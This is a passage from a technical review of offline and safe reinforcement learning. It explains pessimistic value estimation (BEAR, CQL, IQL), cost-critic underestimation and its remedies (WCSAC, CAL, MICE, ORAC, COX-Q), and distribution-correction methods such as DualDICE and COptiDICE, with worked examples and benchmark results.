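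The exact MMD is zero only for identical distributions, so a limit on it would be another closeness limit. BEAR relies on the imprecision of estimating the MMD from small samples. In simulations with ten or fewer samples, Kumar and colleagues found that the estimated MMD between a bell curve and itself was about the same as between the bell curve and a flat distribution over the same range. The limit therefore barely penalises a policy for changing how often it picks each action within that range. They got slightly better results with about four or five samples than with ten.

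The approximation is doubtful for rare actions. Five actions sampled from the robot that brakes 5% of the time include no braking in 0.95⁵, or 77%, of cases. BEAR could then discourage braking even though it is inside the support.

In the main experiment, a partly trained policy collected 1 million steps of data on each of several simulated robots. BEAR consistently outperformed BCQ and TD3, an ordinary actor-critic algorithm. Kumar and colleagues then replaced the MMD with a KL limit. The KL limit gave worse results on Hopper and Walker2d, another walking robot, even after extensive tuning, but it worked well on HalfCheetah. With data from a random policy, TD3 often did well because no action is out of distribution in random data. BCQ did poorly because it stayed too close to the random behaviour.

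*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports later results for BEAR on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. With data from a partly trained policy, BEAR scored 47.6 on Hopper, against 29.0 for behaviour cloning, and 33.2 on Walker2d, against 6.6. When the Hopper data also included expert runs, BEAR scored 4.0 and behaviour cloning scored 111.9. The original BEAR paper had warned that limits on actions can be too cautious when several policies produced the data. It also reported that performance sometimes declined during long training runs.

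### Pessimism as a principle

Pessimism is the sensible rule for offline learning, though optimism can help an agent that is still collecting data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 theoretical work, describes the basic method, which subtracts a penalty from each estimated value. The penalty is small for state-action pairs common in the data and large for rare ones.

Suppose one action has an average reward of 8 over a hundred trials, with a margin of error of 1, and another has an average of 10 over two trials, with a margin of 6. A pessimistic agent compares the lower ends of the two ranges, 7 and 4, and takes the first action. It may miss a better action, but it avoids relying on an average that could be due to luck in only two trials.

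Pessimism also reduces how much the data must cover. An agent without it needs good data on every policy it might consider, because any of them could wrongly look best. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a pessimistic agent can perform about as well as any single policy that the data cover well.

Too large a penalty can produce a poor policy. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) varied the penalty on data from random play in small grid worlds. In the deterministic grids, every setting led to the optimal policy. In FrozenLake, where the agent slips at random, a large penalty produced a policy worse than random. Random play rarely reached the goal there, so the penalty suppressed the few steps that led to the goal.

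### CQL

Counting how often each pair occurs works in a small grid but not with continuous states. CQL (conservative Q-learning) instead adds a term to the critic's training loss:

loss = α × (average Q over actions from μ − average Q over logged actions) + ½ × average (Q − target)²

The last part fits the critic to the Bellman target, as usual. The part multiplied by α lowers the estimates for actions drawn from a distribution μ and raises them for logged actions. In practice, μ gives the most probability to the actions with the highest current estimates, so those estimates are lowered the most.

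With a separate table entry for each action, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the corrected value:

Q(s, a) = target − α × [μ(a) / β(a) − 1]

If μ matches the data, the correction is zero. Suppose instead that μ always brakes in the state where the logged robot brakes 5% of the time. The estimate for braking falls by α × (1 / 0.05 − 1) = 19α, and the estimate for driving on rises by α. Braking must therefore be worth over 20α more than driving on to be rated higher. CQL works like a soft closeness limit, though it places no explicit limit on the policy, and it can penalise a rare safe action heavily.

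Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the policy's average estimated value in each logged state is at or below its true value. Estimates for single actions can still be too high, especially for common ones. The proofs cover tables, linear models and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general.

Kumar and colleagues tested the bound by comparing each policy's predicted value with the discounted reward it earned. The table shows the predicted value minus the actual value on three Hopper datasets. The last column is for a critic that takes the lowest of 20 estimates, another common form of pessimism.

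| Data | CQL | BEAR | Lowest of 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained policy | −7 | +4 | +885,000 |
| Partly trained policy and expert | −43 | +66 | +24,050 |
| Mixture of policies | −11 | +1,399 | +2,470 |

Only CQL underestimated in all three cases. The 20 networks evidently shared their errors, so even the lowest estimate was far too high.

CQL's advantage in reward was greatest on data that combined random and expert behaviour. It scored 110.5 on Hopper and 91.1 on Walker2d, while BEAR scored 10.1 and 1.9. But CQL's performance fell when *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) increased the share of random steps in such data for Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Judging by the formula, this may be because β(a) shrinks as expert actions become rarer, which increases the penalty for choosing them.

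### Cost estimates need the opposite correction

Pessimism means assuming the worse end of the plausible range. For reward that is the low end, and for cost it is the high end:

cautious reward = estimated reward − margin

cautious cost = estimated cost + margin

Suppose a cost critic estimates the future cost of an unfamiliar turn at 0.2, with an uncertainty margin of 0.5, and the limit is 0.5. Adding the margin gives 0.7, so the agent rejects the turn. Subtracting it gives −0.3, which is impossible for a cost that can't be negative, and makes the turn look safer than standing still. A pessimistic reward critic subtracts the margin, so reusing it for costs without changing the sign makes unfamiliar actions look safe.

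For a cost critic, CQL needs the opposite sign on its α term, so that it raises the cost estimates of actions from μ and lowers those of logged actions. With several networks, the critic should use the highest cost estimate instead of the lowest. A critic trained on the combined signal r − λc can keep the original sign, because a lower estimate is then pessimistic about both reward and cost. If the algorithm also uses a separate cost critic to adjust λ, that critic still needs the reversed sign.

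In *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues train their cost critic to overestimate costs outside the data. CPQ, an earlier safe RL method, also assigns high costs to out-of-distribution actions. On safe-only data, pessimism about reward may be enough to keep a policy away from dangerous actions, because those actions are missing from the data.

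High cost estimates also have a drawback. If emergency braking is rare in the log, a critic that raises its cost estimate for everything unfamiliar may make braking look as dangerous as a collision. The agent then has no action that looks acceptable.

### IQL and expectile regression

During training, BEAR and CQL still use the critic's estimates for actions outside the dataset. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) avoids these estimates altogether, an approach known as in-sample learning.

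The simplest version of in-sample learning uses the logged next action in the Bellman target. This is reliable, but it yields the value of the behaviour policy, which averages over good and bad actions. IQL (implicit Q-learning) instead uses expectile regression to estimate the value of the better logged actions.

Ordinary regression finds the number m that minimises the average squared error, (x − m)², which is the mean. Expectile regression multiplies each squared error by τ if x is above m and by 1 − τ if it is below. With τ = 0.9, a value above m counts nine times as much as one below, so m moves up. It settles where the weighted distances balance:

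τ × average distance above m = (1 − τ) × average distance below m

Both averages are taken over all the values, with those on the other side of m counted as zero. Suppose the log contains two equally common actions, one worth 10 and the other 0. The condition becomes τ(10 − m) = (1 − τ)m, so m = 10τ. As τ approaches 1, m approaches 10, the value of the best logged action, without the critic evaluating any action outside the log.

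How quickly m gets there depends on how common the good action is:

| τ | m if the good action is 50% of the data | m if it is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the mean) | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 8.4 |

*From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), which builds a newer kind of policy on IQL's critic, gives 0.7 as the typical value of τ. With that setting, a state where the robot could brake safely but rarely did so gets almost as low a value as one with no safe action. Setting τ close to 1 fixes this in principle but makes training harder.

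IQL trains two functions in alternation and then extracts a policy:

1. V(s), the value of a state, fits an upper expectile of Q(s, a) over the logged actions.
2. Q(s, a) fits r + γV(s′) by ordinary regression.
3. The policy clones the logged actions, giving each the weight exp(k[Q(s, a) − V(s)]), where k sets how strongly it favours good ones.

With k = 3, an action worth 1 more than V(s) gets about 20 times the weight of an action worth exactly V(s).

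Learning V separately from Q keeps IQL from overvaluing an action that turned out well by luck. If the vacuum cleaner drives along the edge of the stairs and its wheels happen not to slip, an expectile over whole outcomes would give that lucky run extra weight. IQL fits V with an expectile over actions only, and fits Q by averaging over the outcomes of each action.

Kostrikov and colleagues first tested IQL on data from a small U-shaped maze, with one optimal run and 99 random ones. Learning the behaviour policy's values and using them for a single step of policy improvement gave a poor policy, because the values fell too quickly with distance from the goal. IQL with τ = 0.95 learned values close to the true optimal ones.

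The larger test used D4RL's Ant Maze tasks, in which a four-legged robot has to reach a goal. Most of these datasets contain few or no good complete runs, so the agent has to join useful parts of different runs. IQL scored 378.0 out of a possible 600 over six datasets, compared with 303.6 for CQL and 100.2 for behaviour cloning. On nine datasets of running and hopping robots, IQL and CQL were nearly equal, at 692.4 and 698.5. IQL took about 20 minutes to train, compared with 80 for CQL.

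The mazes needed a high τ, so Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.9 there and 0.7 for the running robots. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that a high τ cut IQL's total return by 16.2%. It is therefore hard to choose τ without trying the policy.

In-sample training can still produce a policy that takes actions outside the data. The original IQL policy is a Gaussian over actions, with a single peak. If drivers in the log swerve left around an obstacle half the time and right the other half, the fitted peak can fall between the two, and the policy drives straight into the obstacle.

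### Extending in-sample learning to costs

A second IQL critic trained on costs, with a low expectile to find the lowest-cost actions, can describe a different policy from the reward critic. Suppose driving fast has a value of 10 and a cost of 1, driving slowly has a value and a cost of 0, and both are equally common in the log. The reward critic with τ = 0.9 gives 9, and the cost critic with τ = 0.1 gives 0.1. No policy achieves both, because a value of 9 requires driving fast 90% of the time, at a cost of 0.9.

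*C2IQL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2025) avoids this mismatch by estimating cost under the policy that IQL's reward values imply. IQL doesn't represent that policy explicitly during value training, but one can recover it from the expectile. V(s) is a weighted average of the logged actions' values, and the weights form a policy. In the example, that policy drives fast 90% of the time, which gives the correct cost of 0.9. *AlignIQL* (2024) notes that several policies can fit the same V and Q, and chooses the one nearest the behaviour policy. The choice matters for safety because two policies with equal reward can have very different costs.

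A second problem is discounting. Safety limits usually apply to the plain sum of costs over an episode, while a critic learns a discounted sum. With γ = 0.99, ten violations 100 steps ahead count as only 3.7. C2IQL trains an additional model to recover the undiscounted total from discounted values. It also takes the cost limit as an input, so a user can change the limit without retraining. On the DSRL tasks, Liu, Li and Zhang report that it earns higher rewards than the baselines while meeting different cost limits.

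In-sample learning removes the errors that unseen actions introduce into the Bellman target, but it can't estimate costs that are missing from the data. If no logged action led to a violation, every expectile of the logged costs is zero.

### Where the three families stand

All three approaches remain in use, often in combination. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes limiting the policy as the most widely adopted solution, but notes that the limits work well only at the right strength, which varies between datasets. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) extends conservative value estimation from single steps to longer stretches of the logged runs.

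Rankings among these methods are less certain than they appear from published scores. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that many earlier studies had tuned their settings through extensive, undocumented trials in the simulator, although offline learning is supposed to avoid such trials. Under a protocol that counts them, two new hybrid methods substantially outperformed the established ones. One of them, TD3-AWR, combines an actor-critic algorithm with the kind of weighted cloning that IQL uses.

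In an earlier comparison, the better method depended on how many trained policies the user could try. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested IQL against ReBRAC, an actor-critic method with a closeness penalty, on expert data from a robot hand using a hammer. IQL's expected score was 128.7 and ReBRAC's 101.9 if the user could try only one policy, but ReBRAC led by 133.2 to 129.9 if the user could try seven and keep the best. The single-policy result is the relevant one when each trial could injure someone.

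Limiting the policy's actions and adding a cost penalty are often not enough on safety tasks, as the results for BCQ-Lag showed. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that earlier methods may struggle because of errors in the value estimates and an unstable Lagrange multiplier. Its method, CAPS, can use IQL as its base and trains several policies with different balances of reward and cost. In each state, CAPS discards the policies' proposed actions whose estimated cost is too high, then takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward. It was safe on a larger share of the 38 DSRL tasks than the earlier methods, though its choices still depend on the accuracy of the cost critic.

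## Live replay buffers: cost underestimation and COX-Q

An agent that still acts while it learns from a replay buffer can correct its cost critic, but only after a violation. Its cost estimates also tend to be too low. Old data worsen this but are not the only cause.

### Why most safe methods were on-policy

On-policy methods learn only from the current policy's latest runs, so the average cost of those runs shows how safe the policy is, and the next update can respond to it. The average cost in a replay buffer mostly reflects older policies, which may have been more or less dangerous than the current one.

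The drawback is that every update needs new runs. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) proposes an off-policy method called COX-Q. In its navigation tests, the agent updates once on 256 stored steps for every new step, so it uses each step about 256 times on average.

An early off-policy approach turned the limit on total cost into a separate limit for each state. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from a baseline policy that already meets the cost limit and spread the unused part of the limit over the run. If the limit is 10, the baseline's expected cost is 4 and a run lasts 30 steps on average, each step can get an extra allowance of (10 − 4) / 30 = 0.2. Adding these allowances to the baseline's expected cost gives a Lyapunov function L, which sets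 a ceiling on future cost in each state. A new policy must satisfy this condition in every state s:

expected cost now + expected L(s′) ≤ L(s)

Applying the condition step by step from the start of a run shows that the total expected cost is at most L(start), which is 10. One version of the method, safe DQN, learns off-policy with a neural network, so its guarantee depends on how accurately the network estimates cost.

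### Why cost estimates come out too low

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has five possible actions, each with a true long-run cost of 10. Its critic estimates these costs with independent, normally distributed errors that have mean zero and a standard deviation of 3. An agent that minimizes cost picks the action with the lowest estimate. The lowest of five standard normal errors averages −1.163, so the lowest estimate averages 10 − 1.163 × 3, or about 6.5. The chosen action therefore seems to meet a cost limit of 8, although all five actions exceed it.

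| Number of actions | Average of the lowest estimate | Chance that it is below 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 25% |
| 2 | 8.3 | 44% |
| 5 | 6.5 | 77% |
| 10 | 5.4 | 95% |

The bias does not depend on the actions being equally costly. Let a* be the action with the lowest true cost. The lowest estimate can never be higher than the estimate for a*, so if the errors average zero:

E[min Q̂(a)] ≤ E[Q̂(a*)] = Q(a*) = min Q(a)

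The Bellman target then passes the error back to earlier states. Suppose five actions in an earlier state all lead to this state with no immediate cost. With γ = 0.99, their targets average about 6.4 instead of 9.9. If the estimates in the earlier state have new errors of the same size, the lowest estimate averages about 3.

An actor-critic algorithm shifts the actor towards actions with lower estimated cost, which has the same effect as comparing a list of actions. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this happens whenever the Lagrange multiplier λ is above zero. Old data make the bias worse, because extrapolation error adds to the noise in the estimates.

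The bias also moves λ in the wrong direction. With a true cost of 10 and a limit of 8, λ should rise, but an estimate of 6.5 makes it fall, which weakens the penalty on an unsafe policy.

Wu and colleagues measured the bias in SAC-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to the off-policy algorithm soft actor-critic (SAC). They ran the current policy for 100 episodes at various points in training and compared its actual discounted cost with the critic's estimate. The critic severely underestimated cost on both example tasks, and the policy often exceeded the cost limit.

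*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison over 1,000 episodes for two on-policy methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian, and found that both also consistently underestimated cost. Discarding old data therefore does not remove the bias, which can arise whenever a policy minimises a noisy critic's cost estimates.

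### WCSAC and the worst runs

The earliest of four remedies, worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), limits the average cost of the worst runs instead of the average over all runs. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, use a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. In the simplest version, the critic predicts the mean and standard deviation of the total cost and assumes a normal distribution. For the worst 10% of runs, this gives:

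CVaR = mean + 1.755 × standard deviation

With a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 2, the CVaR is about 10, so the policy no longer appears to meet a limit of 8. But this standard deviation measures how much the outcomes vary, not how wrong the critic might be. If the outcomes hardly vary, the CVaR adds almost no margin to the mean, so it doesn't correct an underestimate.

The normal distribution can also be a poor fit. Yang, Simão and colleagues found in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that it may underestimate cost, and that a critic that learns separate quantiles of the distribution is more cautious. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) notes that a weakness remains because WCSAC adjusts λ using the critic's own risk estimate. If that estimate is too low early in training, the penalty stays too weak.

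*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) used WCSAC as a baseline, testing the normal-distribution version with λ fixed at 5 on four simulated robots. On two of them, HalfCheetah and Ant, the worst 10% of episodes had an average cost of at most 25 in all three training runs.

### CAL: a margin that shrinks with new data

CAL (conservative augmented Lagrangian), the method of Wu and colleagues, adds a margin for the critic's own uncertainty. It trains several cost critics on the same data from different starting weights and uses:

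cautious cost = mean of the estimates + k × their standard deviation

If five critics estimate 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.41. Adding k = 2 standard deviations gives a cautious cost of 8.8, which exceeds a limit of 8, while k = 0.5 gives 6.7, which is within it. This margin is useful only if the critics' estimates differ where they are wrong. The 20 reward critics in the CQL experiments evidently shared their errors, and cost critics trained on the same buffer could too.

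CAL also changes how strongly the policy reacts near the limit. For the policy update, it replaces λ with:

effective λ = max(0, λ + c × (cautious cost − limit))

With λ = 3, c = 10 and a limit of 8, a cautious cost of 8.5 raises the effective λ to 8, a cautious cost of 7.9 lowers it to 2, and a cautious cost of 7.5 removes the penalty. The policy therefore returns below the limit quickly after crossing it, but is not pushed far below it.

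This steadier behaviour also improves the data. Because the policy stays in roughly the same region, the buffer fills with new steps from that region, the critics' estimates move closer together, and the margin shrinks. The agent can then move closer to the true limit. An offline agent cannot shrink its margin this way because it collects no new data.

In tests on simulated robots, CAL reached about the same reward and test safety as leading on-policy methods, with far fewer samples and fewer violations during training. Setting k to zero caused many more violations, and the final policy was still unsafe on the PointButton2 and CarButton1 tasks. Without the change to λ, performance swung widely.

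Wu and colleagues also tried CAL on an advertising platform, where a policy bids on behalf of advertisers and must meet each one's target return on investment. Each week, the platform collected 51.2 million bidding records with a fixed policy and then updated the policy. In the fourth week, CAL missed the target in 17.3% of cases, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for the other methods. Advertisers' total payments, which served as the reward, were more than twice as high under CAL as under the next best method.

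### Remembering unsafe states

Gao and colleagues raise cost estimates only near places where violations have occurred. Their method, MICE, keeps a separate memory of unsafe states and adds an "intrinsic cost" to states that resemble them. It measures the similarity between two states from the distance l between compressed versions of them:

similarity = 0.001 / (l² + 0.001)

An identical state has a similarity of 1, and a state at a distance of 0.1 has a similarity of 0.09. The intrinsic cost is the square root of the summed similarities to the nearest stored states, rescaled to keep training stable. The cost critic's target becomes c + β × intrinsic cost + γQ(s′, a′), where β sets the size of the correction. MICE raises β when the critic's estimate is lower than the cost measured in recent runs and lowers it when the estimate is higher. Another factor shrinks β over time so that the critic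 can converge.

MICE substantially reduced violations during training while earning rewards comparable to the baselines. It is an on-policy method whose memory holds unsafe states from the previous version of the policy, but Li and colleagues note that the idea could also work off-policy. It needs recorded violations, because when the memory is empty, the intrinsic cost is zero everywhere, even in dangerous states.

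### ORAC and the problem of too much caution

High cost estimates can stop an agent from discovering a safe solution. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a small maze with two routes to a goal. The short route normally costs 2, but costs 20 if a hidden guard is present. The long route always costs 4, and the limit is 5. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short route costs 4.7 on average, so a method that limits average cost accepts it. A method that limits cost in the worst 5% of outcomes should take the long route.

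WCSAC found the long route in only 60% of training runs, and in 30% when the chance of a guard was 10%. In the other runs it got stuck and took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated the cost of the long route and so never explored it properly.

Their method, ORAC, learns a cautious policy but explores with a more optimistic one. For exploration only, it adds a margin to estimated reward and subtracts one from estimated cost, then shifts each action towards whatever looks better under these estimates. ORAC found the long route in all runs with the 15% guard and in 80% of runs with the 10% guard.

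McCarthy and colleagues also tested ORAC on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 10. The table shows average reward and the average cost of the worst quarter of episodes.

| Method | PointGoal1: reward | PointGoal1: cost | PointButton1: reward | PointButton1: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 35.1 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 36.1 |
| WCSAC | 32.1 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| ORAC | 32.8 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 12.7 |

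SAC-Lag exceeded even the looser limit on average cost, averaging 15.5 on PointGoal1 and 19.7 on PointButton1. The differences between WCSAC and ORAC are small compared with the variation between training runs.

ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration. It subtracts a margin from uncertain cost estimates, which steers the agent toward the actions whose danger is most uncertain. The results correct the critic, but the agent violates constraints while collecting them.

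### How COX-Q explores

COX-Q keeps ORAC's optimistic exploration but limits its cost. It also changes the critics, each of which predicts a set of quantiles for total reward or total cost. COX-Q pools the quantiles from all the critics, sorts them, and can drop the highest reward quantiles and the lowest cost quantiles. Dropping the lowest cost quantiles counteracts the tendency to underestimate cost. For example, if the pooled cost values are 0, 1, 4, 6 and 9, their mean is 4, but dropping the lowest two raises it to 6.3.

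The exploration rule first chooses a direction for changing the policy's usual action. If the estimated cost is within the limit, COX-Q uses the direction that raises reward fastest. If the estimated cost is over the limit, COX-Q starts with the direction given by weighing reward against cost using λ, then checks that this direction would neither raise cost nor lower reward.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner is over its cost limit near the stairs. Each unit of extra speed would raise estimated reward by 3 and estimated cost by 1, while each unit of left turn would raise reward by 1 and leave cost unchanged. With λ = 1, the combined direction is two units of speed for every unit of turning, which still raises the cost. COX-Q removes the speed increase from this direction, so the robot only turns.

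With λ = 5, the combined direction is two units of braking for every unit of turning, which lowers both cost and reward. COX-Q changes this to 0.5 units of braking for every 1.5 of turning. Estimated cost still falls, but estimated reward stays the same. The rule can therefore correct excessive caution as well as excessive risk. (These examples assume that the policy's actions vary equally in speed and turning. COX-Q otherwise adjusts the calculation for the difference.)

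The next choice is how far to move. If the direction lowers cost, COX-Q takes the longest step allowed. If the direction raises cost, the step must fit within the remaining budget:

longest safe step = (limit − estimated cost) / rise in cost per unit

If the cost limit is 10, the estimated cost is 8, and each unit of movement raises the cost by 0.5, the agent can move 4 units. If the agent is already over the limit and moving in that direction would raise the cost, it does not move.

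All of this depends on the critics, so COX-Q also checks the costs that the agent has actually incurred. It averages the cost of the most recent steps in the replay buffer, then reduces the maximum step length if the average is over the limit and increases it if the average is under. It leaves older steps out of this check because they come from earlier policies and would make the average misleading. Other methods reweight old steps to estimate which states the current policy visits.

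### Tests on robots and in traffic

Li and colleagues compared COX-Q with on-policy methods and with SAC-Lag, CAL, WCSAC and ORAC. In the velocity tasks, four simulated robots had to move quickly without exceeding a speed limit. COX-Q needed fewer steps to learn than the on-policy methods, and its test cost soon fell almost to zero. Its training cost stayed close to the limit, while each of the other off-policy methods had higher training costs on at least one robot. None of the other methods trained the humanoid robot to walk fast enough to reach the speed limit, so their low costs on that robot are weak evidence of safety.

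The comparison with CAL needs some care because Li and colleagues used one update for every new step, while CAL's original experiments used 20. They chose one because more updates made CAL too cautious when the only cost signal was 0 or 1.

In five navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10, COX-Q earned at least as much reward as the other off-policy methods, with the clearest gains on CarButton1, CarButton2 and PointPush1. The on-policy methods met the cost limit but earned much less reward. COX-Q's training and test costs exceeded the limit early on, when the critics underestimated cost, but both ended below it. COX-Q did not drop any quantiles in these tests because dropping them slowed learning when rewards and costs were rare.

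The new exploration rule made little difference in navigation. Reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, and a version with the quantile critics alone performed about as well. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are rare, underestimating them is a bigger obstacle than exploration.

The driving tests used SMARTS, a traffic simulator in which other vehicles react to the agent. Li and colleagues trained each method once in each of three scenarios (overtaking, an intersection without traffic lights, and a T-junction) for 512,000 steps, then ran 2,000 test episodes. The table shows totals across the three scenarios. Unsafe events are collisions and departures from the road, and a timeout means the vehicle failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds. ORAC used COX-Q's type of critic here, so the methods in the last two rows differ mainly in how the agent explored.

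| Method | Unsafe events in training | Test collisions | Test timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID (on-policy) | 14,179 | 709 | 0 |
| SAC-Lag | 5,290 | 282 | 2 |
| CAL | 3,958 | 245 | 19 |
| ORAC | 10,641 | 143 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 132 | 5 |

COX-Q had slightly fewer test collisions than ORAC, but with one training run per scenario, that difference could be due to chance. The gap in timeouts was much larger. ORAC timed out 985 times, 887 of them in overtaking, where it often avoided risk by failing to finish. COX-Q also had less than half as many unsafe events in training as ORAC, although CAL had fewer still.

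Even so, 4,582 unsafe events would be unacceptable on a real road. Each step lasts a quarter of a second, so the three training runs total about 107 hours of driving, with roughly 43 unsafe events an hour. The cost limit was nearly zero, so the agent exceeded it throughout training. The adjustment based on recent costs would therefore have reduced exploration to nothing, and Li and colleagues switched it off.

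COX-Q's acknowledged weakness is that its exploration rule assumes accurate critics. Early in training, the critics have little data and can be badly wrong, so the rule does not effectively control the cost incurred while collecting more. The uncertainty estimates may also be unreliable, because all the critics learn from the same pooled quantiles, which can make their estimates similar even for actions that are almost absent from the buffer.

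### When violations become rare

As a policy becomes safer, fewer violations enter the buffer, and newer steps gradually replace the old ones. If one stored step in 1,000 is unsafe, a random batch of 256 steps has about a 77% chance of containing no unsafe ones. The critic then learns mostly from safe behaviour and can forget what led to earlier violations.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) addresses this with two buffers, one for safe steps and one for steps that lead to a failure. Every training batch takes a fixed share from each, so the critic keeps learning from failures after they have become rare. The critic predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay upright for the next half-second, and a filter adjusts any action that would make a fall more likely. Only the critic learns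 from replayed data, since the policy is trained with PPO, an on-policy algorithm.

With this system, the robot completed more runs under random pushes and noisy actions than with PPO alone or with another learned safety filter. The main experiments did not test the two buffers separately, so their contribution is unclear.

Fixing the share of failures in each batch also distorts the critic's risk estimates. If half of each batch is unsafe but only one in 1,000 real steps is, a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to a real risk of about 0.1%. This may not matter for a filter with a suitable threshold, but anyone using the prediction as an expected cost would need to correct it.

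Too many early failures can cause the opposite problem. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to cross a small island without entering the water. After early penalties, it rated every position as dangerous and moved back and forth between a few squares near the start. When the agent also received its distance from the water, it explored more widely and learned to reach the goal.

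In most tasks, nobody can supply such a distance, so Mani and colleagues train a model on the agent's stored experience to predict how many steps remain before a violation. The policy receives this prediction as part of its state. For on-policy algorithms, the model has its own buffer, which discards data from older policies to keep the prediction relevant to the current policy.

Whether an episode continues after an accident also affects the buffer. When Li and colleagues let driving episodes continue after the vehicle left the road, it often stayed there until time ran out. These useless unsafe steps filled the buffer and severely slowed learning, so they ended each episode at the accident instead.

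An earlier method, *Replay For Safety* (Szlak and Shamir, 2021), deliberately changes the balance by replaying the worst recorded outcomes of actions whose rewards vary widely. Suppose an action earns 2 in 90% of cases and loses 10 in the rest, for an average of 0.8. If 30% of the updates for that action are set aside to replay the loss and the others are sampled as usual, the loss makes up 37% of what the agent learns from, and the apparent average falls to −2.4. The agent will then prefer a dependable action worth 0.5. Szlak and Shamir introduce this distortion, which Lin warned about, to make the agent more careful.

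Szlak and Shamir prove that tabular Q-learning still converges if the replay probabilities converge, and they obtained safer policies in two small grid worlds. The method can exaggerate only dangers the agent has already encountered, because it needs at least one bad outcome to replay.

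## Estimating where a policy will go: COptiDICE and its 2025 correction

COX-Q measures its recent cost from the newest steps in the buffer, but an offline agent collects no new steps. It can instead weight the old ones so that each situation counts roughly in proportion to how often the new policy would encounter it. The 2022 method COptiDICE uses these weights both to choose a policy and to estimate its cost. In 2025, researchers found that a popular way to improve the training of such methods ruins their cost estimates, and proposed a fix.

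### Weighting the old data

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner works in a flat where each place is a single state. The table compares where the robot spent its time in the logged data with where it would spend its time under a new policy.

| Place | Share of the data | Share under the new policy | Correction w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 60% | 90% | 1.5 |
| Bedroom | 38% | 0% | 0 |
| Landing by the stairs | 2% | 10% | 5 |

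The last column is the distribution correction:

w(s, a) = d(s, a) / d_data(s, a)

Here d is the new policy's stationary distribution, or how often it visits each state-action pair, and d_data is the distribution of the stored steps. Averaging the weighted cost over the data gives the new policy's average cost per step:

average cost = E_data[w(s, a) c(s, a)]

If the cost is 1 on the landing and 0 elsewhere, the estimate is 0.02 × 5 × 1 = 0.10. Without the weights it would be 0.02, five times too low. Dividing by 1 − γ turns the average into a total discounted cost, which is 10 if γ = 0.99.

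Finding w without running the new policy is the hard part. An older method, importance sampling, weights each stored run by the product of its action ratios, where each ratio is the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. If the old policy turns left half the time and right otherwise, and the new one turns left 80% of the time, each left turn has a ratio of 1.6 and each right turn has a ratio of 0.4. A stored run of 20 left turns then gets a weight of about 12,000, while a run of 20 right turns gets a weight near zero. A few runs therefore dominate the estimate, and the problem grows exponentially with run length. The method also needs the old policy's action probabilities, which many logs don't include.

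Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, avoid both problems by estimating w directly. They train a function ν(s, a) to minimise:

½ E_data[x(s, a)²] − (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀, a₀)], where x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γ E[ν(s′, a′)]

The actions a₀ and a′ come from the new policy. The second term uses only starting states, yet it equals the average of x over the state-action pairs the new policy would visit. When the discounted values of x are added up along a run, each −γν(s′, a′) cancels the ν of the next step, leaving only the first ν. Each state-action pair therefore contributes ½ d_data x² − d x to the loss, which is smallest when x = d / d_data. This ratio is the correction w, so the method needs only stored transitions, starting states and the new policy's choice of actions to estimate it.

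### A linear program over visits

DualDICE evaluates a policy that already exists. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, look for the best policy by choosing the visiting frequencies d themselves. They solve this problem:

maximise Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) − α D(d, d_data)

subject to:

- Σ d(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ limit
- Σ d(s′, a′) = (1 − γ) p₀(s′) + γ Σ d(s, a) p(s′|s, a), for every state s′
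- d(s, a) ≥ 0

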